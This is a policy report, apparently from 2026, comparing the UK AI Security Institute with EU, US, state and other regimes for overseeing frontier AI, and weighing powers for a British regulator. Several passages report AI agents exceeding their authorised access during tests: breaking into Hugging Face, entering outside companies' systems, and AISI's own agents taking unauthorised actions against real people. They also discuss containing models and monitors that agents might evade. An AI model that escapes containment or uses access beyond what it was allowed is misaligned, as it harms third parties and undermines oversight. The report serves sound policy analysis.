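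Regulators' funding has been a concern since the policy began. GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation* describes the Ada Lovelace Institute's warnings in 2023 about gaps in regulators' coverage and resources. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, which the Commons science committee called clearly insufficient that May. AISI's budget for 2025/26 alone was more than six times that amount. The comparison is rough because regulators also spend their ordinary budgets on AI, but it suggests that much of the new money for expertise went to a body without enforcement powers.

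Some of AISI's work helps the regulators. Anyone can use its Inspect software, so a regulator doesn't have to build its own tools for testing a chatbot. In December 2025 AISI also described its work with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material, one of the harms that Ofcom is investigating on X. But many of AISI's most detailed tests concern hacking, weapons and loss of control, which are mostly outside the general regulators' fields. A model's score on a simulated cyber-attack doesn't help Ofcom decide whether X took proportionate steps to protect people in Britain.

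Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told Narayan, the AI minister, in the Commons on 20 May 2026 that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates, he replied that many of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law "very robustly". Dodds's criticism was a little unfair to AISI, which could not have blocked Grok even if it had foreseen the images. Narayan's answer was incomplete, because Ofcom had said three months earlier that the law did not let it investigate how the standalone service generated the images.

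### Testing without enforcement

The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to this problem in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it found that AISI had built "world-class technical capacity" but still relied on companies' cooperation, and that AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action, leaving a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The group wants a dedicated regulator to close that gap.

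The Fable 5 case supports the finding, but closing the gap by routinely passing AISI's findings to Ofcom or the ICO as evidence for a fine would probably lead some developers to share less with AISI. Developers give it unprotected models and details of their safeguards partly because it cannot punish them.

Banks volunteer for the FCA's AI trials even though it can fine them, which suggests that this conflict is manageable. But banks need the FCA's permission to operate, while frontier developers don't need permission from AISI.

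The government's position later shifted. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in August, after AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. By October ministers had tabled their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. It could cover developers whose models energy companies or data centres rely on, even if the developers had no other connection to those industries.

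## What other governments have built

The European Union has given a public body most of the legal powers over frontier developers that AISI lacks. The United States has no equivalent regulator, but in June 2026 its government forced a company to take two frontier models off the market. Several other countries have set up institutes that test and advise, as AISI does.

### Which models the European rules cover

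The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the sections of the 2024 AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control among its examples of such harm.

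The Act uses a compute threshold to pick out these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, so it covers more models. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, so a small but powerful model like o1-mini could come under the stricter rules if the Commission noticed it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act.

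The Commission explains in its guidance on enforcement that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of these models. The AI Office should therefore hear about a new model before its release, whereas AISI depends on the developer to contact it.

A code of practice turns the Act's broad duties into more detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not. The Commission has told companies that it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

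### What the AI Office can demand

If the AI Office suspected that a developer had underestimated how much its model helps hackers, it would probably begin with an informal technical discussion, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If that failed, Article 91 of the EU AI Act would let the office demand documents and information.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows a test to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. The office must consult a board of representatives from the member states before any test.

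The EU's rules on access are unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to a model, including its weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what the testers tried. AISI has to negotiate for each of these.

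The regulation also covers testers' independence. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best candidates have worked for the industry, so this may rule some out.

If the test confirmed the suspicion, the Commission could ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict supply of the model, or withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. A developer can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

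Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to a company that gives misleading information or denies access to its model.

Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act.

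The AI Office has the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer can release one without waiting for the office to test it. The power concerns models on the market, so it fits poorly with a model that only the developer's own staff use. For such a model, the office would have to rely on its power to demand better safeguards, and it is disputed whether the Act reaches that far.

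### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

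By then the office had more urgent questions to ask, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

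It has not recalled anything so far. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control.

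In early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of the AI Office using its powers to test a model, restrict one or fine a developer.

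Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Ofcom's investigation of X had not reached a ruling on Grok's images after nine months. But the formal requests let the AI Office insist on better answers when the voluntary ones were inadequate, whereas AISI could only have asked again.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The incidents also exposed a weakness in the AI Act, which exempts research. Both companies' agents misbehaved during tests, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption puts these tests outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

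The Commission's argument looks stronger for a model already on sale, because the developer has a continuing duty to manage its risks. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Europeans could already buy Sol, OpenAI would find it harder to treat the episode purely as research. The lawyers' objection is more convincing for a model that nobody outside the company had used.

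More cases of this kind are likely. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. If they are right, a regulator with some of the strongest powers over AI in the world could do little about the incidents that have most alarmed governments.

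### How many experts the AI Office has

The AI Office employed more than 140 people in the months before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit in late July. The unit probably has about 20 to 40 technical specialists, compared with more than 100 at AISI.

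Those specialists have a wider job than AISI's. Besides supervising the developers of the most capable models, the AI Office now enforces rules on chatbots and deepfakes when one company makes both the model and the product. That should include standalone Grok, which Ofcom said it could not investigate over illegal images. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December.

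A report by the research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. He also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, so the AI Office can't simply hire outsiders to make up the shortage. Officials with the right to inspect a model's weights still need the technical expertise to do it.

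### The American testing institute

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Like AISI, it has no power to compel a developer to do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release.

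CAISI also studies foreign models, and it doesn't need the developer's agreement if the weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks.

CAISI's budget is small, but the Commerce Department also runs export controls, which can restrict foreigners' access to American technology. In June 2026 the department applied them to a frontier model.

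### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials use classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that officials can then take up to 30 days to assess a model, down from 90 in an earlier proposal, before the developer shares it with trusted partners. The general public usually gets a model after those partners, so the whole delay can be longer than a month.

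The order disclaims compulsory licensing. It probably could not have imposed it anyway, because that would require a statute and the order cites none. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would immediately block a permit system that had no statute behind it.

A statute already authorized export controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied them to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too when Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, perhaps because a company that sells a chatbot online can't easily check every user's nationality.

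The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days, once Anthropic had blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had discovered. This is the best evidence so far that a stop power can get a weakness fixed. AISI could not have held the release back over its own findings. The stoppage also cut off everyone who relied on the models, including people using Mythos 5 for cyber defence.

### Why critics call it licensing

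At first it was unclear whether the government was singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in a legal dispute over military contracts. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought OpenAI's experience settled the question. OpenAI gave the government the names of the few partners who could use GPT-5.6 from 26 June. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.

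No published order required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that none was needed, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. On this view, the scheme is voluntary in name only, because officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing body does. An October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

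The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but people on the right have made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory approval. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, adds that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

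The administration's approach may not even qualify as licensing, because a company that applies for a licence normally knows what it has to prove and can appeal if it fails. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but kept it secret, and according to The Information it was still refusing to release information about it in November. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Because the framework is secret, developers can't design models to meet its standards or tell whether officials apply the same standards to their rivals.

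Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, as a "trusted partner", use a new model before an election, but doesn't let the Democratic National Committee use it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria or a record of decisions, outsiders might not find out if it did.

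The think tank accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as he has to disclose the decision and the company can challenge it in court. Members of Congress have introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

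Even under such a law, officials could hardly publish the details of a dangerous test, since attackers would read them too. But they could say which dangers they test for, how long a review may take and who hears an appeal.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws that regulate frontier developers mainly by requiring disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

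The companies report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mostly with earthquakes, fires and floods. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. AISI has no right to such information. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

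New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours. The version she agreed with legislators creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's duties begin in January 2027, so it has no record yet.

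These penalties are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on research. They may still deter a company that cares about its reputation, because a lawsuit by the attorney general would be public. Neither state's office can license a model or approve its release.

The definitions matter at least as much as the fines. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under that heading, though it was one of the most serious incidents of the year. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said after the summer's incidents that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". She called for compulsory reporting and the ability to investigate. California requires some reporting, but its emergency office has no team of model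 testers to investigate incidents.

### Japan, Germany and the international network

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. The institute writes guidance on testing and brings together several ministries, but has no regulatory powers. This fits Japan's 2025 AI law, which promotes the technology and sets no fines for developers. Germany has since founded an AI Security Institute. LawAI's analysis refers to "virtual beginnings and open questions", so it is too early to compare the German institute's work with AISI's.

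The institutes cooperate through a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea. The network can't give orders to companies or its own members. It mainly produces shared testing methods, such as the guidance members completed in Seoul in July 2026.

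A joint test in 2025 shows why this is useful. Led by Singapore's institute, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers, compared with human reviewers. Testing only in English could therefore miss weaknesses that affect most of the world's users, and no single institute is likely to have fluent speakers of all ten languages.

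Both models were open-weight, so the exercise did not need their developers' permission. Tests of unreleased closed models are harder to share because those models contain trade secrets and sometimes pose security risks. Membership of the network did not stop the White House from asking companies to withhold such models from AISI in autumn 2026.

### Whether powers brought access, skill or action

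| Body | Legal right to test a model | Power to stop supply | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Information requests; no known test under its powers, restriction or fine |
| US Commerce Department | No | For exports | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |
| CAISI | No | No | Voluntary tests; some flaws fixed |
| California's emergency office | No | No | Receives incident reports |
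| New York's new office | No | No | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| AISI | No | No | Voluntary tests of more than 30 systems; some flaws fixed |

Legal powers have not yet given the EU better access to models than AISI gets by asking. AISI published results on Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for Anthropic to offer it access. The AI Office's right to demand access to a model came into force only that August, so the comparison reflects Britain's head start more than the value of the right. The first compulsory evaluation will be a better test of that right, especially if the developer objects or the White House tells it to refuse.

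Legal powers have not brought technical expertise either. AISI has more than twice as many technical specialists as the EU AI Office's safety unit, though the AI Office can impose a fine many times larger than AISI's annual budget. Some researchers may prefer working at an institute that focuses on experiments to working at a regulator that also has to prepare legal cases. But Britain also started earlier and hired more people, and the EU could hire as many if it spent the money.

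The Commerce Department, which is not an AI regulator, acted fastest. It took three days to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the Commission was still reading replies months after the summer's incidents. The Commission is slower partly because it has to identify a breach of the Act and, in an ordinary case, give the company time to answer. Its emergency power could narrow the gap, but nobody has tried it on a frontier model.

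The American case also weakens the argument that a government without a frontier regulator leaves developers alone. When officials became worried enough, they used a law written for another purpose. The law let them act against a model that foreigners could use, but gave them no published test for deciding when the model was safe to return. Anthropic got its models back after fixing one weakness, but other developers still can't look up which weaknesses would lead the government to withdraw a model or how to get it back.

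## The powers proposed for a British frontier regulator

In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers have not introduced a bill, and a research institute, two parliamentary committees and a campaign group have made their own proposals. Other regulators, in Britain or Brussels, already have most of the proposed powers. It is less clear how those powers would work on companies that are mostly American, or whether AISI should hold them.

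### How the promised law lapsed

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not name a bill. According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, said the party would put developers' voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require developers to release their safety data.

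Ministers under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, later planned to compel developers to submit models for testing before release. They never put the plan to Parliament, and it lapsed in Starmer's last months in office.

Worry about growth was probably part of the reason. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer said Britain feared that regulation would impede growth, and pointed to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought this was a mistake and complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity across the economy but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, had already argued that well-designed rules could speed up the use of AI by encouraging investment and increasing public trust.

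Burnham's government has moved closer to legislation without committing to it. In September it declined to support a bill to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could overpower human control. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Two weeks later Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

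At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about this, and one of them, John Buyers of the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but probably commits no crime, and it can lawfully train on material it has licensed.

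Even if Narayan was right, copyright law would stop companies only from training models in Britain. Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because it accepted there was no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. British customers can buy access to models that American companies trained in the United States, and copyright law does nothing to make those models safer.

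On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office announced that ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. They would also explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight. Officials still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies that run essential services. The amendment that Smith criticised, which would allow inspections of some AI companies, belongs to the same bill.

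By the end of November, Burnham had adopted four international principles on AI but had not announced a frontier AI bill. The Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass the cyber bill, which covers data centres and managed IT providers and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The next day, Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws".

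### Who proposes what

| Proposal | Main concern | Who would enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2026 | Nobody has to act on the risks AISI finds | A dedicated regulator |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of redress | A new AI regulator |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Ten gaps in Britain's controls on frontier AI | A regulator separate from AISI |
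| ControlAI's draft bill, 2026 | Superintelligence | The Home Secretary, or a public authority acting on the Home Secretary's behalf |

These bodies would have different jobs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline and recognises faces in public places. It wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk. The regulator it proposes would therefore deal with many organisations that use AI, as well as the companies that develop it, while a frontier regulator would supervise only a few companies. If Parliament gave both jobs to one body, complaints about everyday uses could easily take up most of its time.

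The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on frontier models. It began hearing evidence for its inquiry on 13 October, when former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI. The committee published its report five weeks later.

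Its ten gaps cover most of the powers discussed below. The committee doubts that any one approach is enough and suggests combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its response should come in January 2027.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the only one of the four proposals written as a draft law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, planned to present a bill of that name to the Commons in September, and it was the bill the government declined to support. It has little chance of becoming law, but its detailed clauses are useful because they show problems that can be missed in a list of principles.

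### Deciding who is covered

The first gap the committee identifies is that Britain has no agreed definition of which harms matter or how much risk is acceptable. This comes even before the question of which companies a frontier law should bind. The committee thinks the government, rather than developers or scientists, should decide this and answer to Parliament for it.

Once Parliament had settled the aim, it could let ministers set a threshold based on computing power, spending or capability. A company that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, which would check the figures and add the company to a public list. The other duties would then apply to it.

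ControlAI's bill defines superintelligence by capability, as a system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Waiting to see whether a system does this would be dangerous, so the bill also regulates "precursors", which include computing power and four skills, one of which is the ability to break into computer systems independently.

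Some models already have this skill. Mythos Preview, for example, took over a simulated company network in April 2026. Under the bill, work designed to materially improve such a skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which would be a crime. Researchers in Britain who train a model to find flaws before criminals do could struggle to show that the ban doesn't cover their work, and a benevolent purpose is no defence under the bill.

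To help find developers, the bill would require selected suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one uses and, if known, the purpose. This is a practical way to detect a secret training run in a British data centre, but it would not detect one abroad.

Another problem is that a threshold based on research spending could miss companies that adapt open-weight models. Suppose a British start-up downloads a Chinese model, trains it further on hacking and sells the result. The start-up has spent little, and the original developer is beyond the regulator's reach. The regulator could cover such cases by designating companies based on what their models can do, whatever they spent. It would still need to learn that the model existed, probably from AISI's testing of products on the market.

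### Compelling access

The second gap the committee identifies is the lack of a legal power to get access to models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models" and proposes a fairly modest way to fill the gap. Ritchie wants Britain to enforce the promises that most frontier companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to identify and manage risks, including by testing models before deployment, and to be open with governments about how they had done so.

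Companies would find it awkward to call their own Seoul commitments unreasonable, but those commitments let them do much of the testing themselves, so enforcing them would not automatically give AISI access. A law would need to specify who tests, which version they get and for how long. If it only required companies to "provide the model before release", a company could comply by handing it over the night before. Anthropic gave AISI the final version of Fable 5's safeguards so late that the testers were still working when the company released the model.

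A more useful duty would start the testing period when the company delivers a near-final version of the model, with and without its safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. Ten working days, the period METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, would be a reasonable minimum, with more time for a model much more capable than the last. The company would have to report later changes, and the regulator could restart the period after a large one, such as removing a filter.

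ControlAI would give inspectors much stronger powers. In a "challenge inspection", they could enter business premises, copy records and require the company to let them operate and test any AI system. They could forbid the company to watch the test or keep details of it, so that it could not train the model to pass next time. The Home Secretary could order an inspection if the company already has duties under the bill or if there is reasonable suspicion of certain serious offences. Obstructing an inspector could lead to two years in prison.

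Inspection would work on premises in London. If the model is on servers in California and the British office only sells subscriptions, inspectors could question the sales staff and learn little. The regulator would then have to rely on the company's wish to keep selling in Britain, which gives the regulator some influence over a planned release but very little over a model the company uses only internally in the United States.

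### Independent checks of safety claims

The committee and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, both want independent verification of developers' safety claims. A developer may say, for example, that its new model can't meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, or that its staff can detect a misbehaving agent. Burnham suggested that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

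Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies sometimes have good reason to redact, since a description of their monitoring could help attackers evade it. But if the company decides what to remove, readers have to trust it on the point the evaluator was supposed to check.

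The regulator could solve this by receiving the full report and deciding what to publish. The company would hand over its test results and let the experts repeat some of the tests. It could ask for trade secrets to stay private, but the regulator would make the final decision.

If companies have to prove only the claims they choose to publish, they may publish fewer. The regulator would therefore need to specify some claims that every covered company must make, for example about which dangerous capabilities the company tested for and how it contains agents during tests.

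Embedding experts in companies would help most with internal models, because they could see how staff use and supervise those models. But an expert who spends a year in the developers' office may come to share their view of what is normal. The regulator could move experts between companies every few months, though each would then spend much of the time learning how a new company works.

Fast releases make all this harder. In October the Cabinet Office promised to support AI verification and said it would give details in the coming months. This developing field involves checking claims about how companies build and test their systems. Until its methods mature, many verifiers will be able to confirm that a company ran a test but not that the test measured the right thing.

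### Reports of incidents and near misses

When something goes wrong, the company would have to tell the regulator which model was involved, what it did and who might be affected. The regulator would then warn possible victims and check whether other developers had seen the same behaviour.

Breese writes that by October 2026, agents built by American frontier companies had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A regulator that learned of the first attack quickly could have warned other governments. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had examined the country's readiness for AI security incidents. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises the think tank's warning that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, grows as AI becomes more powerful and more widely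 used.

The cyber bill's 24-hour reporting deadline is a possible model, but it is written for attacks on essential services and the IT companies that support them. If an agent in a Californian laboratory attacks an unconnected software developer, the laboratory might owe the British government no report. A British hospital attacked by the same agent may have to report the attack without knowing that an AI company was responsible.

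A deadline also needs a clear starting point. AISI's own agents attacked real people in an incident that began on 25 July and that AISI detected on 28 July. A 24-hour deadline running from discovery would have given the institute until 29 July, while one running from the event would have put it in breach of the law before it knew there was a problem. Starting from discovery is fairer, but it rewards companies that don't look hard for problems, so the regulator could also require companies to monitor their agents.

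Near misses such as AISI's also need a definition. A rule requiring a separate report for every forbidden action would have produced 19 reports from that one set of tests. A better rule would require one report, filed promptly, for each connected series of actions, and regular totals for minor actions.

Companies may hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment. ControlAI would have ministers create a scheme to protect people who report accidents, provided they had taken the required precautions. ControlAI would also set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers and make retaliation a crime. The Commons committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers as its tenth gap. An employee may be the only person who could tell the regulator about an incident that stays inside a company.

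### An approval gate

The Commons committee lists the lack of safety evidence before release as its fifth gap, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights discusses prior approval for high-risk activities. Requiring companies to produce evidence is less strict than requiring a licence, because the regulator might only receive the documents, not approve them. If a company must wait for the regulator's answer before release, however, the requirement becomes a form of prior approval.

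The gate's main advantage is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. AISI's November warning about the limits of current safety methods doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous, so it would not justify stopping one. But if the developer had to prove its model was safe enough, those limits would count against its release.

The main danger of requiring a regulator's approval is that nobody may be able to prove that an advanced model will behave as intended. A strict regulator could then approve nothing, while a lenient one would approve models on evidence it knew to be weak, and the public might take the approval as a guarantee. AISI has avoided this problem so far by refusing to certify models.

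The regulator would also have a lot of work. OpenAI and Anthropic made about seven releases or updates between 1 September and 7 October 2026. If each had needed a 30-day review starting on its release date, the regulator would have had as many as six under way at the end of September. It could reduce the load by reviewing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together, since they are the same model, and by requiring only notification for minor updates. That exemption would give companies an incentive to describe large changes as minor.

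Requiring approval before release suits open-weight models better than most other powers do, because developers cannot recall weights once they are published. The committee treats the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap. The regulator could require tests of a British developer's model in which experts try to remove its safeguards through further training, as any user could do after release. But most open-weight developers are foreign and would publish without seeking approval.

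A gate at release has no effect on internal use. In October the AI Security Institute wrote that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Parliament could add a second gate before a company gives a new model to its own staff, but developers use many experimental versions and often can't predict which ones will be important. It would probably be more practical to set containment rules, such as no internet access by default, and inspect companies for compliance.

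### A stop power

A stop power would let the regulator restrict or halt deployment of a model that had already passed its tests or had never been required to pass them. This would fill the seventh gap the committee identified.

ControlAI's bill proposes two kinds of order, a suspension notice and an emergency direction. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if a company has broken the law, or is likely to, and continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The bill sets no maximum length for these notices. An emergency direction could apply to a company that has done nothing wrong. It requires only that the Home Secretary reasonably believes one of the listed skills is approaching a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary. The direction must state the evidence and can last six months. Ministers can renew it if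 they give Parliament their reasons.

Both versions could apply to internal use, since they cover activities and equipment as well as products. Officials could order staff at a London laboratory to stop a training run that day. The bill gives the company no appeal to a tribunal, so it would have to ask the High Court for judicial review. Judges would mostly consider whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, and would be reluctant to substitute their own view of the danger.

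Other regulators face fuller appeals, and a frontier regulator probably would too. Its evidence might be too weak to withstand one. Suppose AISI asks 40 novices to plan a dangerous experiment, half of them with the new model. Six of the 20 with the model write a workable plan, compared with three of the 20 without it. The developer's lawyers would point out that, even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour more than one time in five.

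With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But a trial of that size could take weeks, and the release may be days away. Parliament could let the regulator act for a short time on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to continue. For example, a reasonable suspicion might justify a 14-day pause, while a longer pause would require a completed trial.

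A pause can be effective even after release if only the developer hosts the model, because the company can switch off access. It can't do that with an open-weight model.

### Penalties

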